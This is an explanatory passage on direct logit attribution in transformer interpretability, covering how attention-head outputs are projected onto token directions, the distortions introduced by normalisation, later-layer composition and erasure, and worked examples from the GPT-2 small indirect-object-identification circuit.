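# Projecting attention-head outputs onto an answer: what the score measures, and how later layers and redundant heads distort it

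## How is an attention head's output turned into a score?

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one part of a language model, usually an attention head, pushes the model towards a particular next word. A transformer language model arrives at its prediction by adding up vectors, and every attention head supplies one of them. Each word the model can produce has a direction in the same vector space. The head's score for a word is the dot product of the head's vector and that word's direction (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates).

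A score made by projecting a head's output onto any direction is called a projection score. When the direction belongs to an output token, the method is called direct logit attribution (DLA). DLA is popular largely because a single run of the model gives the score for every head. But it measures only the head's direct effect on the model's output, and leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output.

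### A running sum

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. For each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. A typical layer has an attention part, whose heads work in parallel and move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately.

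*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can't overwrite what is already there, so it can remove something only by adding its negative.

Most software stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which obscures the fact that each head contributes separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that you get the same output if you slice this matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its own block and add up the products. So "the output of a head" is a well-defined vector as wide as the stream, and a layer's attention output is the sum of these vectors.

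### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head copies information from some positions to another, using two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the information comes from. The head multiplies the stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at the current and all earlier positions by another to get keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights.

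The output-value circuit (OV) settles what travels. A value matrix $W_V$ compresses the stream at each source position, often to 64 or 128 numbers, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to full width again. Writing $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$ after the normalisation that layers usually apply to their input, the head's output at position $i$ is

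$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

An attention head's weights depend on the residual stream in a complicated way, but once they are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with the attention weights fixed at those values. They studied simplified models with attention layers but no MLP layers, and set normalisation aside. In these models, the second run computes a linear function of the input tokens.

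### From a vector to a logit

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. Row $y$ of $W_U$, written $u_y$ below, is the direction for token $y$.

Just before the unembedding comes the final normalisation, which rescales the stream so that its size stays within a sensible range. In the variant called RMSNorm, the model divides the final stream $r$ by its root-mean-square size $\sigma(r)$, the square root of the average squared coordinate, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With $G$ for the diagonal matrix of gains, the logit of token $y$ is $u_y \cdot G r / \sigma(r)$. Since $r$ is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

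$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_c \frac{u_y \cdot G c}{\sigma(r)},$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding, every head's output and every MLP layer's output at the final position. The term for a head is its DLA score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, wrote out this derivation at the level of whole layers for a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, with $\sigma$ frozen at the value it took in the actual run. With that value in place the sum involves no approximation. The terms add up to the logit.

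GPT-2, the model in many of the classic experiments, uses LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average coordinate and adds a learned bias. This makes little difference to the argument, because subtracting the average is linear and the bias contributes a constant. Elhage and colleagues note that one can fold everything except the division by the scale into the neighbouring matrices.

### Three heads and two names

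In this example, a model whose stream has three coordinates must choose between "Mary" and "John". Mary's unembedding direction is (3, 0, 2) and John's is (0, 3, 2). The three heads are in the last layer, no MLP layer follows, and all gains equal one. The final stream is (5, 1, 1). Its squared coordinates average 27/3 = 9, so $\sigma$ = 3. Each entry below is a dot product divided by 3.

| Component | Vector written | Mary's logit | John's logit | Mary minus John |
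|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, −1) | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Head A | (6, 1, 0) | 6.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Head C | (0, 0, 2) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Sum | (5, 1, 1) | 5.67 | 1.67 | 4 |

The last column is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. A difference of 4 makes Mary about 55 times as likely as John, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Head A contributes more than the whole difference, and head B reduces it. Head C has a fairly high score on Mary alone, but its score on the difference is zero because it raises both names equally.

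We can split head A's score of 5 by source position, because a head's output is a weighted sum over source positions. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\,(u_y \cdot G\, W_O W_V x_j)/\sigma(r)$. Suppose head A puts attention weight 0.6 on the token "Mary", where its output-value circuit produces (10, 0, 0), and 0.1 on "John", where it produces (0, 10, 0). The remaining 0.3 goes to the first token of the text, from which it copies nothing. Attending to Mary adds 6 to the logit difference, and attending to John subtracts 1.

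### What the score takes for granted

The frozen scale is the assumption most likely to cause errors. In the toy model, head B's score of −1 implies that deleting it should raise the logit difference from 4 to 5. But deleting it changes the final stream to (6, 1, 1), whose root-mean-square size is 3.56 instead of 3, so the true difference is 4.21. A model with three heads exaggerates this effect because each head makes up so much of the stream, but the effect also occurs in real models because the score divides by a quantity that the head itself helped to set. The scale also varies from prompt to prompt, so the same vector can get different scores on different inputs. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) mentions this complication for its own measurements.

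Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a head can have a large raw score without affecting the model's prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) corrects for this by centring the logits, which means subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. McGrath and colleagues do the same. Using a logit difference also works, because any amount added equally to both tokens' logits cancels.

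Centring compares a token with the whole vocabulary, whereas a difference between two names compares it with only one rival. The difference therefore drops every component that favours names in general over other words, as head C might. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work for this. A model that completes a sentence with "Mary" must work out both that a name belongs there and which name it is, and the logit difference isolates only the second. Restricting the score in this way is fair if the researcher says so.

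The derivation above assumes that a head's output is added to the stream unchanged, so it needs a further correction for some newer models, which normalise each attention layer's output first. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from Google, describes normalising both the input and the output of every attention and MLP layer. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that keeps both normalisations. According to the architecture comparison in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), the first Gemma normalised only inputs, and Gemma 4 normalises both.

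*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works out the consequence for Gemma 2. The layer first adds up its heads' outputs into a vector $\hat{x}$, then divides by the root-mean-square size of $\hat{x}$ and multiplies by learned gains, and only this result enters the stream. What a head really adds is therefore

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{(1+\gamma_2)\odot h}{\text{RMS}(\hat{x})},$$

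where $\gamma_2$ holds the learned gains and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Projecting the raw $h$ gives the wrong answer for such a model, and by more than a constant factor, since unequal gains also turn the vector. And the second frozen scale belongs to the whole layer. Removing one head changes $\text{RMS}(\hat{x})$ and with it the contribution of every other head beside it, even though those heads compute exactly what they did before.

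Gemma 2 applies another nonlinearity after the unembedding, passing each final logit $o$ through $30\tanh(o/30)$ to keep it between −30 and 30. A raw logit of 20 becomes about 17.5. The curve's slope there is 0.66, so a small addition to the raw logit raises the capped logit by about two thirds as much. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared Gemma 2 with and without this cap and found that the cap accounts for most of the difference between Gemma 2 and other models in how well a first-order approximation describes the readout. Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with a normalisation of queries and keys. This changes the attention weights, which are held fixed when computing the projection score, so no correction is needed.

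### From whole layers to single heads

The idea of reading intermediate vectors through the unembedding dates from a 2020 technique called the logit lens. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network, to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and that even where it seems to work, the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths.

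Elhage and colleagues argued that because the stream is only a sum, it makes more sense to multiply out the weights and see how each summand connects to the logits than to study the stream as a whole. They showed the "logit effect" of individual heads, $W_U W_O r$, where $r$ is the head's result vector before its output matrix, evaluated at the token that came next in the text. This is DLA without the normalisation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then projected the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small onto the directions of two competing names, an experiment that has been the field's standard example ever since.

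The split by source token came into regular use with Chughtai and colleagues, who studied how models recall facts in prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". In Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, they split each head's score on the correct answer between the tokens of the subject (the Colosseum) and those of the relation (is in the country of). They called a head a subject head if its average score through the subject tokens was more than ten times that through the relation tokens, a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and a mixed head otherwise.

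Splitting each head's score by source position showed behaviour that a single number per head would have hidden. Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised "basketball" significantly. Relation heads raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, without particularly favouring the right one. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the information at a source position may have come from elsewhere. By the middle of the network, the stream at the position of "country" may hold information that earlier heads brought there from "Colosseum". The source position and the origin of the information mostly coincide in short prompts, but may not in longer texts.

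In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They give a model conflicting system and user instructions, and compute how much each instruction contributes through each head to the logit of the first output token. Where the user instruction contributes more than the system instruction, they scale up the head's value vectors at the system tokens and scale down those at the user tokens. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the share of answers that obeyed the system instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0%. Their formula ignores normalisation, but this matters little when comparing two instructions through the same head, since both would share the same final scale. The improvement in obedience doesn't measure the score's accuracy, because the edited values also change what every later layer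 receives.

A head's output can also be projected onto a direction that doesn't belong to a single token, such as the sum or difference of two token directions. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a tiny model with one layer and two heads to pick whichever of two names a sequence did not repeat. Adhikari projected each head's output onto the directions for the correct and incorrect names, and onto their sum and difference. One head's output lay closest to the sum, so it raised both names, while the other's lay closest to the difference. Added together, the two outputs roughly cancel on the wrong name and reinforce each other on the right one, and the model solves its task perfectly. Scores on single tokens would have made the heads' different roles harder to see. Because the model has no later layers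 and no normalisation, the projection score fully describes what a head's output does, which is rare.

A direction can also come from inside the network. Elhage and colleagues multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights. They call the product virtual weights, and it describes how much the later layer reads from the earlier layer's output. By the same logic, a head's output can be projected onto a direction that a later head uses in its query, instead of a direction taken from the vocabulary.

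### Direct, indirect and total effect

Researchers use three terms from causal inference to describe what the projection score measures and what it misses. Suppose an experimenter replaces a head's output $h$ with another vector $h'$ and measures the effect on a logit or a logit difference.

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the head's output is replaced and every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when all later components also recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The indirect effect is the change when the head stays at $h$ but the later components are set to the outputs they would have produced after the replacement. If the final scale is frozen, the model's output is a plain sum, so the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

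The link to the score is short. With the scale frozen, swapping $h$ for $h'$ changes the logit directly by

$$\frac{u_y \cdot G(h' - h)}{\sigma(r)} .$$

If $h'$ is zero, this is minus the DLA score. Zeroing head A in the toy model has a direct effect of −5 on the logit difference. Suppose a later MLP layer responds to the altered stream by adding 2 more in Mary's favour than it did before. The indirect effect is then +2 and the total effect is −3. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. Papers differ on the sign of the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues define it as the change that the replacement causes, which is negative for a helpful head, while Rushing and Nanda define it as the head's contribution in the intact model, which is the score itself.

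The model computes the logits for the next token from the residual stream at the final position, so only a component that writes there can affect them directly. McGrath and colleagues observe that anything written at an earlier position has to pass through at least one more attention head to affect the prediction.

Ablation, the usual way to measure a component's total effect, replaces the component's output and lets the rest of the model run. The result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head is passing on, and keeps information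 that is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on another prompt. The replacement is a vector the model actually produces, but the choice of prompt adds noise. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement and found that the layer's own contribution fell to about zero on average but varied substantially between replacements. When the experimenter chooses the other prompt to differ from the original in one specific respect, the procedure is usually called activation patching.

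For these replacements, $h'$ is not zero, so the direct effect equals minus the score only if $h'$ has no projection on the direction being scored. For a head that writes names, the average over many prompts may well favour names in general, but it should favour Mary and John about equally, which is another practical reason to use a logit difference.

### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on projection scores comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, each a single token long. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher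 logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A difference of that size on a single prompt would make the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. A circuit is a set of components said to carry out a particular behaviour. "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

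| Group | Heads | Where it writes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | Record there that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
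| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final position | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final position | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final position | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final position | Mostly take over the copying of names if the name movers are missing |

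Mean-ablating every head outside the 26-head circuit left the logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit reproduces 87% of it. The reference prompts for the ablation used the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about each name's role.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, not projection. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt, but only along chosen routes. Here the route ran from the head to the final stream, with all other heads held at their original outputs. The MLP layers on the way recompute their outputs, so "direct" covers slightly more here than in the definition above. Replacing the outputs of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

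Wang and colleagues then used projection to work out what these heads were doing. Over 500 examples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They also ran a version of the test that depends on a head's weights rather than on where it attends. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's output-value circuit as though the head attended only to that position, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to the result. For all three name movers, the name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output, and the name appeared in the top five 98% of the time.

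Wang and colleagues left the final LayerNorm out of the dot products behind the correlation. They note this in a footnote, adding that their attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar correlations. This is plausible, because a correlation does not change when every score shrinks by the same factor and should change little when the factor varies modestly between prompts. However, without the LayerNorm the dot products are not in units of logits, so dividing them by 3.56 does not give a head's share of the answer.

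## Why can a head with a score near zero be essential?

A head can determine the answer without directly adding to its logit, by changing what later heads do. Thirteen of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit work this way. They establish which name the sentence repeats, and the name movers then turn that information into logits, so the name movers get high projection scores while the thirteen heads score near zero. An early head may also score low because it writes useful information in directions that the unembedding doesn't convert into logits, so the information affects the logits only after later layers have transformed it.

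### How one head changes another

Because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier heads, an earlier head can affect a later one through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Let $h_i$ be the vector that the earlier head writes at position $i$, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the matrices of the later head. Before the softmax, the later head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

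$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. If we set normalisation aside, $x_i$ is the sum of $h_i$ and everything else in the stream at that position. The earlier head's contribution by each route is then

$$\text{Q: } \frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{K: } \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{V: } A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,h_j .$$

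The Q and K terms add to the attention score, so they change which positions the later head attends to. The V term adds to the later head's output, so it changes what the head copies.

V-composition is the easiest to follow. With the attention weights fixed, we can project the V term onto a token's direction. Since $h_j$ is a weighted sum over source positions, the two heads together behave like one head that moves information from the earlier head's source to the later head's destination. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. We can't treat Q- and K-composition this way, because the softmax makes the weight on each position depend on the scores of all the others. But these harder kinds matter in practice. Elhage and colleagues found significant K-composition and no significant V-composition in the two-layer model without MLP layers that they studied.

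### A head that only directs another head's attention

Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", and its residual stream has three coordinates. Mary's unembedding direction is (1, 0, 0) and John's is (0, 1, 0), so the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. The model has no normalisation, and only two heads write to the stream at the final position.

Head 1, in the first layer, writes (0, 0, 2.2) if the sentence repeats "John" and (0, 0, −2.2) if it repeats "Mary". Head 2, in the second layer, uses the third coordinate as its query. Its key is 0 at "Mary" and −1 at "John", and it copies (5, 0, 0) from "Mary" and (0, 5, 0) from "John". When "John" is the repeated name, the attention scores are 0 for "Mary" and −2.2 for "John". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

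| Head 1 writes | Head 2's attention to Mary and John | Head 2 writes | Mary's logit minus John's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2.2), as in the intact model | 0.9 and 0.1 | (4.5, 0.5, 0) | 4 |
| Nothing (zero ablation) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, −2.2), from a prompt that repeats "Mary" | 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.5, 4.5, 0) | −4 |

Head 1's projection score on the logit difference is exactly zero in every row, and head 2's score in the intact model is 4, the whole difference. Yet head 1 determines the answer. Deleting it makes the two answers equally likely, and replacing its output with its output from the other prompt reverses the model's choice. The scores correctly measure head 1's direct effect as zero, but they don't rank the heads by importance.

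Adhikari trained a real model that resembles this one, with two layers of one head each, on a symbolic version of the IOI task. The second layer used the first layer's output mainly through its queries and keys.

### Writing at an earlier position

Only outputs at the final position directly affect the prediction, so whatever a head writes at the second "John" has no direct effect on the word predicted after "to", even if the vector points straight at "Mary".

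A researcher could still project that vector onto Mary's direction and get a large number. But the number would measure the head's effect on the prediction of the word after "John", which is "gave" in the standard example.

Information written at an earlier position can reach the final position only through a later head's keys or values. Queries can't carry it there, because a head computes its query from the residual stream at the position where it writes. Q-composition can still contribute to an earlier step in the path, when both heads write at the same earlier position.

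### From the repeated name to the right answer

The IOI circuit uses all three kinds of composition. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the chain runs as follows.

1. The previous-token heads' output changes the key at "went", the token after the first "John".
2. At the second "John", the induction heads look for a position whose preceding token was also "John", so they attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads attend straight to the first "John". Both groups record that the name is a repeat and where it stood before.
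3. The S-inhibition heads work at the final position, where they put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John". They copy the information that the duplicate-token and induction heads left there.
4. This changes the name movers' queries, so they attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, instead of "John".

| Link | Kind | Where the sending heads write | Their projection score for this work |
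|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token to induction heads | K-composition | "went" | Zero |
| Duplicate-token and induction to S-inhibition heads | V-composition | Second "John" | Zero |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Q-composition | Final position | Small |
| Name movers to the logits | Direct | Final position | Large |

The S-inhibition heads are like head 1 in the example. They write at the final position, so their outputs enter the final stream and could have scored highly. But they did not stand out when Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits.

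Wang and colleagues found the chain by working backwards. After identifying the name movers, they patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries and recomputed everything after that. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out, and patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They then applied the same procedure to the S-inhibition heads and found that these heads' values mattered most, which led them to the heads that write at the second "John".

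The S-inhibition heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid, whichever name is there. Together these signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John", and the position signal has the larger effect. To find where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where that signal was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. So these early heads mostly contribute information about a place in the sentence, which has no natural counterpart among the vocabulary's directions.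 Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this information.

Changing the input also shows how much the model relies on detecting repeats. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the difference was 3.64, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the drop.

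The model's weights offer separate evidence for the last link between heads. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured the overlap between the directions one head can write in and the directions another head reads for its queries, keys or values. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between what S-inhibition head 8.10 writes and what name mover 9.6 reads for its queries was among the strongest of its kind. They argue that their measure works better than the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which multiplies the two heads' matrices and can be dominated by a few large directions.

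Both measures are computed without a prompt, so they describe only what a pair of heads could do. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that any given later head uses for queries or keys. Overlap is therefore common, and only a test on actual prompts can show which overlaps matter. Later sections cover the size of these interactions and the methods that attribute attention scores to earlier heads.

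Heads can also act through MLP layers, which the chain above leaves out. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do it when they removed all the later ones together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes MLP layers as often transforming information or retrieving facts. A head might bring "Colosseum" to a position where an MLP layer then supplies "Italy". The head's score on "Italy" could be zero even though the answer depends on that head.

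### Directions the unembedding does not read

The unembedding has a direction for every token, but Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can use the other dimensions to pass information to one another.

A head's attention can depend on just a few directions, so an earlier head that writes strongly in one of them can control it while barely projecting onto any name. For each pair of positions in IOI sentences, Franco and Crovella split a GPT-2 small head's attention score into 64 terms, one for each pair of matching directions in its query-key matrix. Usually 20 or fewer terms accounted for the score, and often just two or three did.

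Information meant for the output may also be in a different form in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compared which coordinates of the residual stream tend to vary together at each layer of Pythia-12B. After two extreme coordinates were removed, the pattern changed smoothly with depth, so layers further apart were less alike. The final layer, which the unembedding is fitted to, often differed sharply from the ones before it. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often gave the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers.

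The same thing happens with the outputs of single components. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The relevant components were readable through the raw unembedding only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looked like noise. They were readable from layer 3 with a learned correction for each layer. An MLP unit in layer 3 promoted "worst", an MLP unit in layer 5 gave "opposite", and an attention head in layer 5 gave words that often complete superlatives, such as "ever" and "imaginable". A readable output doesn't prove that the model relies on it, but the raw score would have given no reason to look at these early components.

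### The tuned lens as a correction

That learned correction is the tuned lens, introduced in 2023 to repair the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$ it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and applies them to the stream $x$ before the final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the constant $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, but not the model, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the trained lens was much more accurate than the logit lens and less biased towards particular tokens.

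Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, apply the same correction to individual heads. Leaving out the final normalisation, as they do, a head's score on token $y$ changes from $u_y \cdot h$ to

$$u_y \cdot A_\ell h .$$

The constant $b_\ell$ drops out because it belongs to no particular head. The correction was tested on Gemma-3-27B in a search for heads that find an answer in a long text that doesn't state it word for word. Two heads in layer 11 appeared among the high scorers only after the correction, while most high scorers stayed in layers 35 to 60. The correction did not improve the ranking overall. Ablating the top few heads by raw score did more damage than ablating the top few by corrected score. The corrected ranking was better only when many heads were ablated.

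The correction may also do little in the layers that need it most. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the learned matrix was effectively the identity in roughly the first third of the network. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens there only because of its constant, which is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether such a bias explained early tuned-lens predictions and concluded that they reflected real information in the stream. For scoring heads, the matrix matters more than this disagreement about the constant, because if $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, a head's corrected score is almost the same as its raw one.

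How well a fixed matrix can stand in for later heads depends on the signal. Gema and colleagues say that a linear correction can in principle account for later attention but not later MLP layers. The claim about attention holds for V-composition if the attention weights stay fixed, but Q- and K-composition pass through a softmax, which is nonlinear. The lens would still work in the two-head example, because a positive third coordinate always goes with "Mary" and a negative one with "John". Training would therefore produce a matrix that turns (0, 0, 2.2) into a logit difference of 4, and head 1's score would reflect its contribution.

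But this works only because head 1's signal identifies a name. A position signal, such as "avoid the second name", corresponds to a different answer whenever the names change, so no fixed matrix can turn it into the right token. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send two signals, and the position signal is the more important one, so the tuned lens should miss most of what these heads do. It should also miss the nine heads that write at earlier positions, because it learns to predict the token right after the position it reads.

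Training the lens to match the final prediction can also hide intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to get to "Mars" before it could answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, which displaced "Mars". A head that supplies such a step would be hard to recognise from its readout. They propose a Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned matrix with an average derivative that measures how much the final stream changes, at the current and all later positions, when the stream at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. On prompts with an intermediate step, ablating the directions this lens found for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating those from the other two lenses. Including later positions lets it capture some effects that the tuned lens misses. But the derivative is averaged over a thousand prompts, so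 it captures what a direction usually leads to and can miss what a head's output does in a particular sentence.

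## Why can a head with a large score have little lasting effect?

A later component can read a head's output and cancel some or all of it, which researchers call erasure. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 1.4. The head raises the final difference by only 0.6, but its projection score is 2 because the score depends only on the head's own output.

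The −1.4 counts towards the MLP layer's own score, so the scores of all the components still add up to the logit difference. The mistake is to read the head's score as the amount by which the logit difference would fall without the head.

The head's lasting effect also depends on whether the MLP layer is responding to it. The layer might subtract 1.4 on this prompt whatever the head does. Every score would then be the same as before, but removing the head would lower the total by the full 2.

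| | Head, intact model | MLP layer, intact model | MLP layer, head removed | Total effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer responds to the head | 2 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| MLP layer subtracts 1.4 regardless | 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 2 |

Only the first row is a case of erasure. The two rows are identical for the intact model, so scores from a single run can't distinguish them.

A later component's response can also be larger than the head output that caused it. Gema and colleagues point out that when later heads cancel a head's output, the head's score can have the opposite sign from its true contribution. That would happen here if the MLP layer responded with −2.6.

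### The memory-management hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues suggested why a model might write information to the residual stream and later delete it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it. Deleting information that no later layer needs, which they called memory management, would therefore free up space.

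Their evidence was a set of hints in the weights. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$, so the matrix turns certain vectors into negative multiples of themselves. If such a head puts attention weight $a$ on its own position and its matrix turns $h$ into $-\lambda h$, it adds $-a\lambda h$ to the stream. With $a\lambda = 0.7$, 30% of $h$ is left. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these components might delete information only in some circumstances rather than routinely clearing space.

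On this hypothesis, components in intermediate layers use the information before it disappears, so a head could be essential even if its output doesn't survive to the end.

### A head that six later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later vector $a$, they defined the projection ratio

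$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

If $b$ is (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.6, 5), the ratio is 0.6/2 = 0.3, so 30% of $b$ remains. A component whose output points against $b$ has a negative ratio.

They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and computed the ratio for every head and MLP layer. Head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. The ratio between the stream and L0H2's output rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote against L0H2. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output, with the middle half of cases between 70.0% and 112.8%. In at least a quarter of cases, the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

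To check that the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input those heads use to compute their values, while the rest of the model received it as usual. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and they estimate that around 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this route. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2 in the altered run, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output.

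This shows that the model writes a vector and then removes it. It is less clear whether it does so to manage memory, because the experiments don't identify a component that uses L0H2's output before it is removed, or one that uses the space afterwards.

### What erasure does to the score

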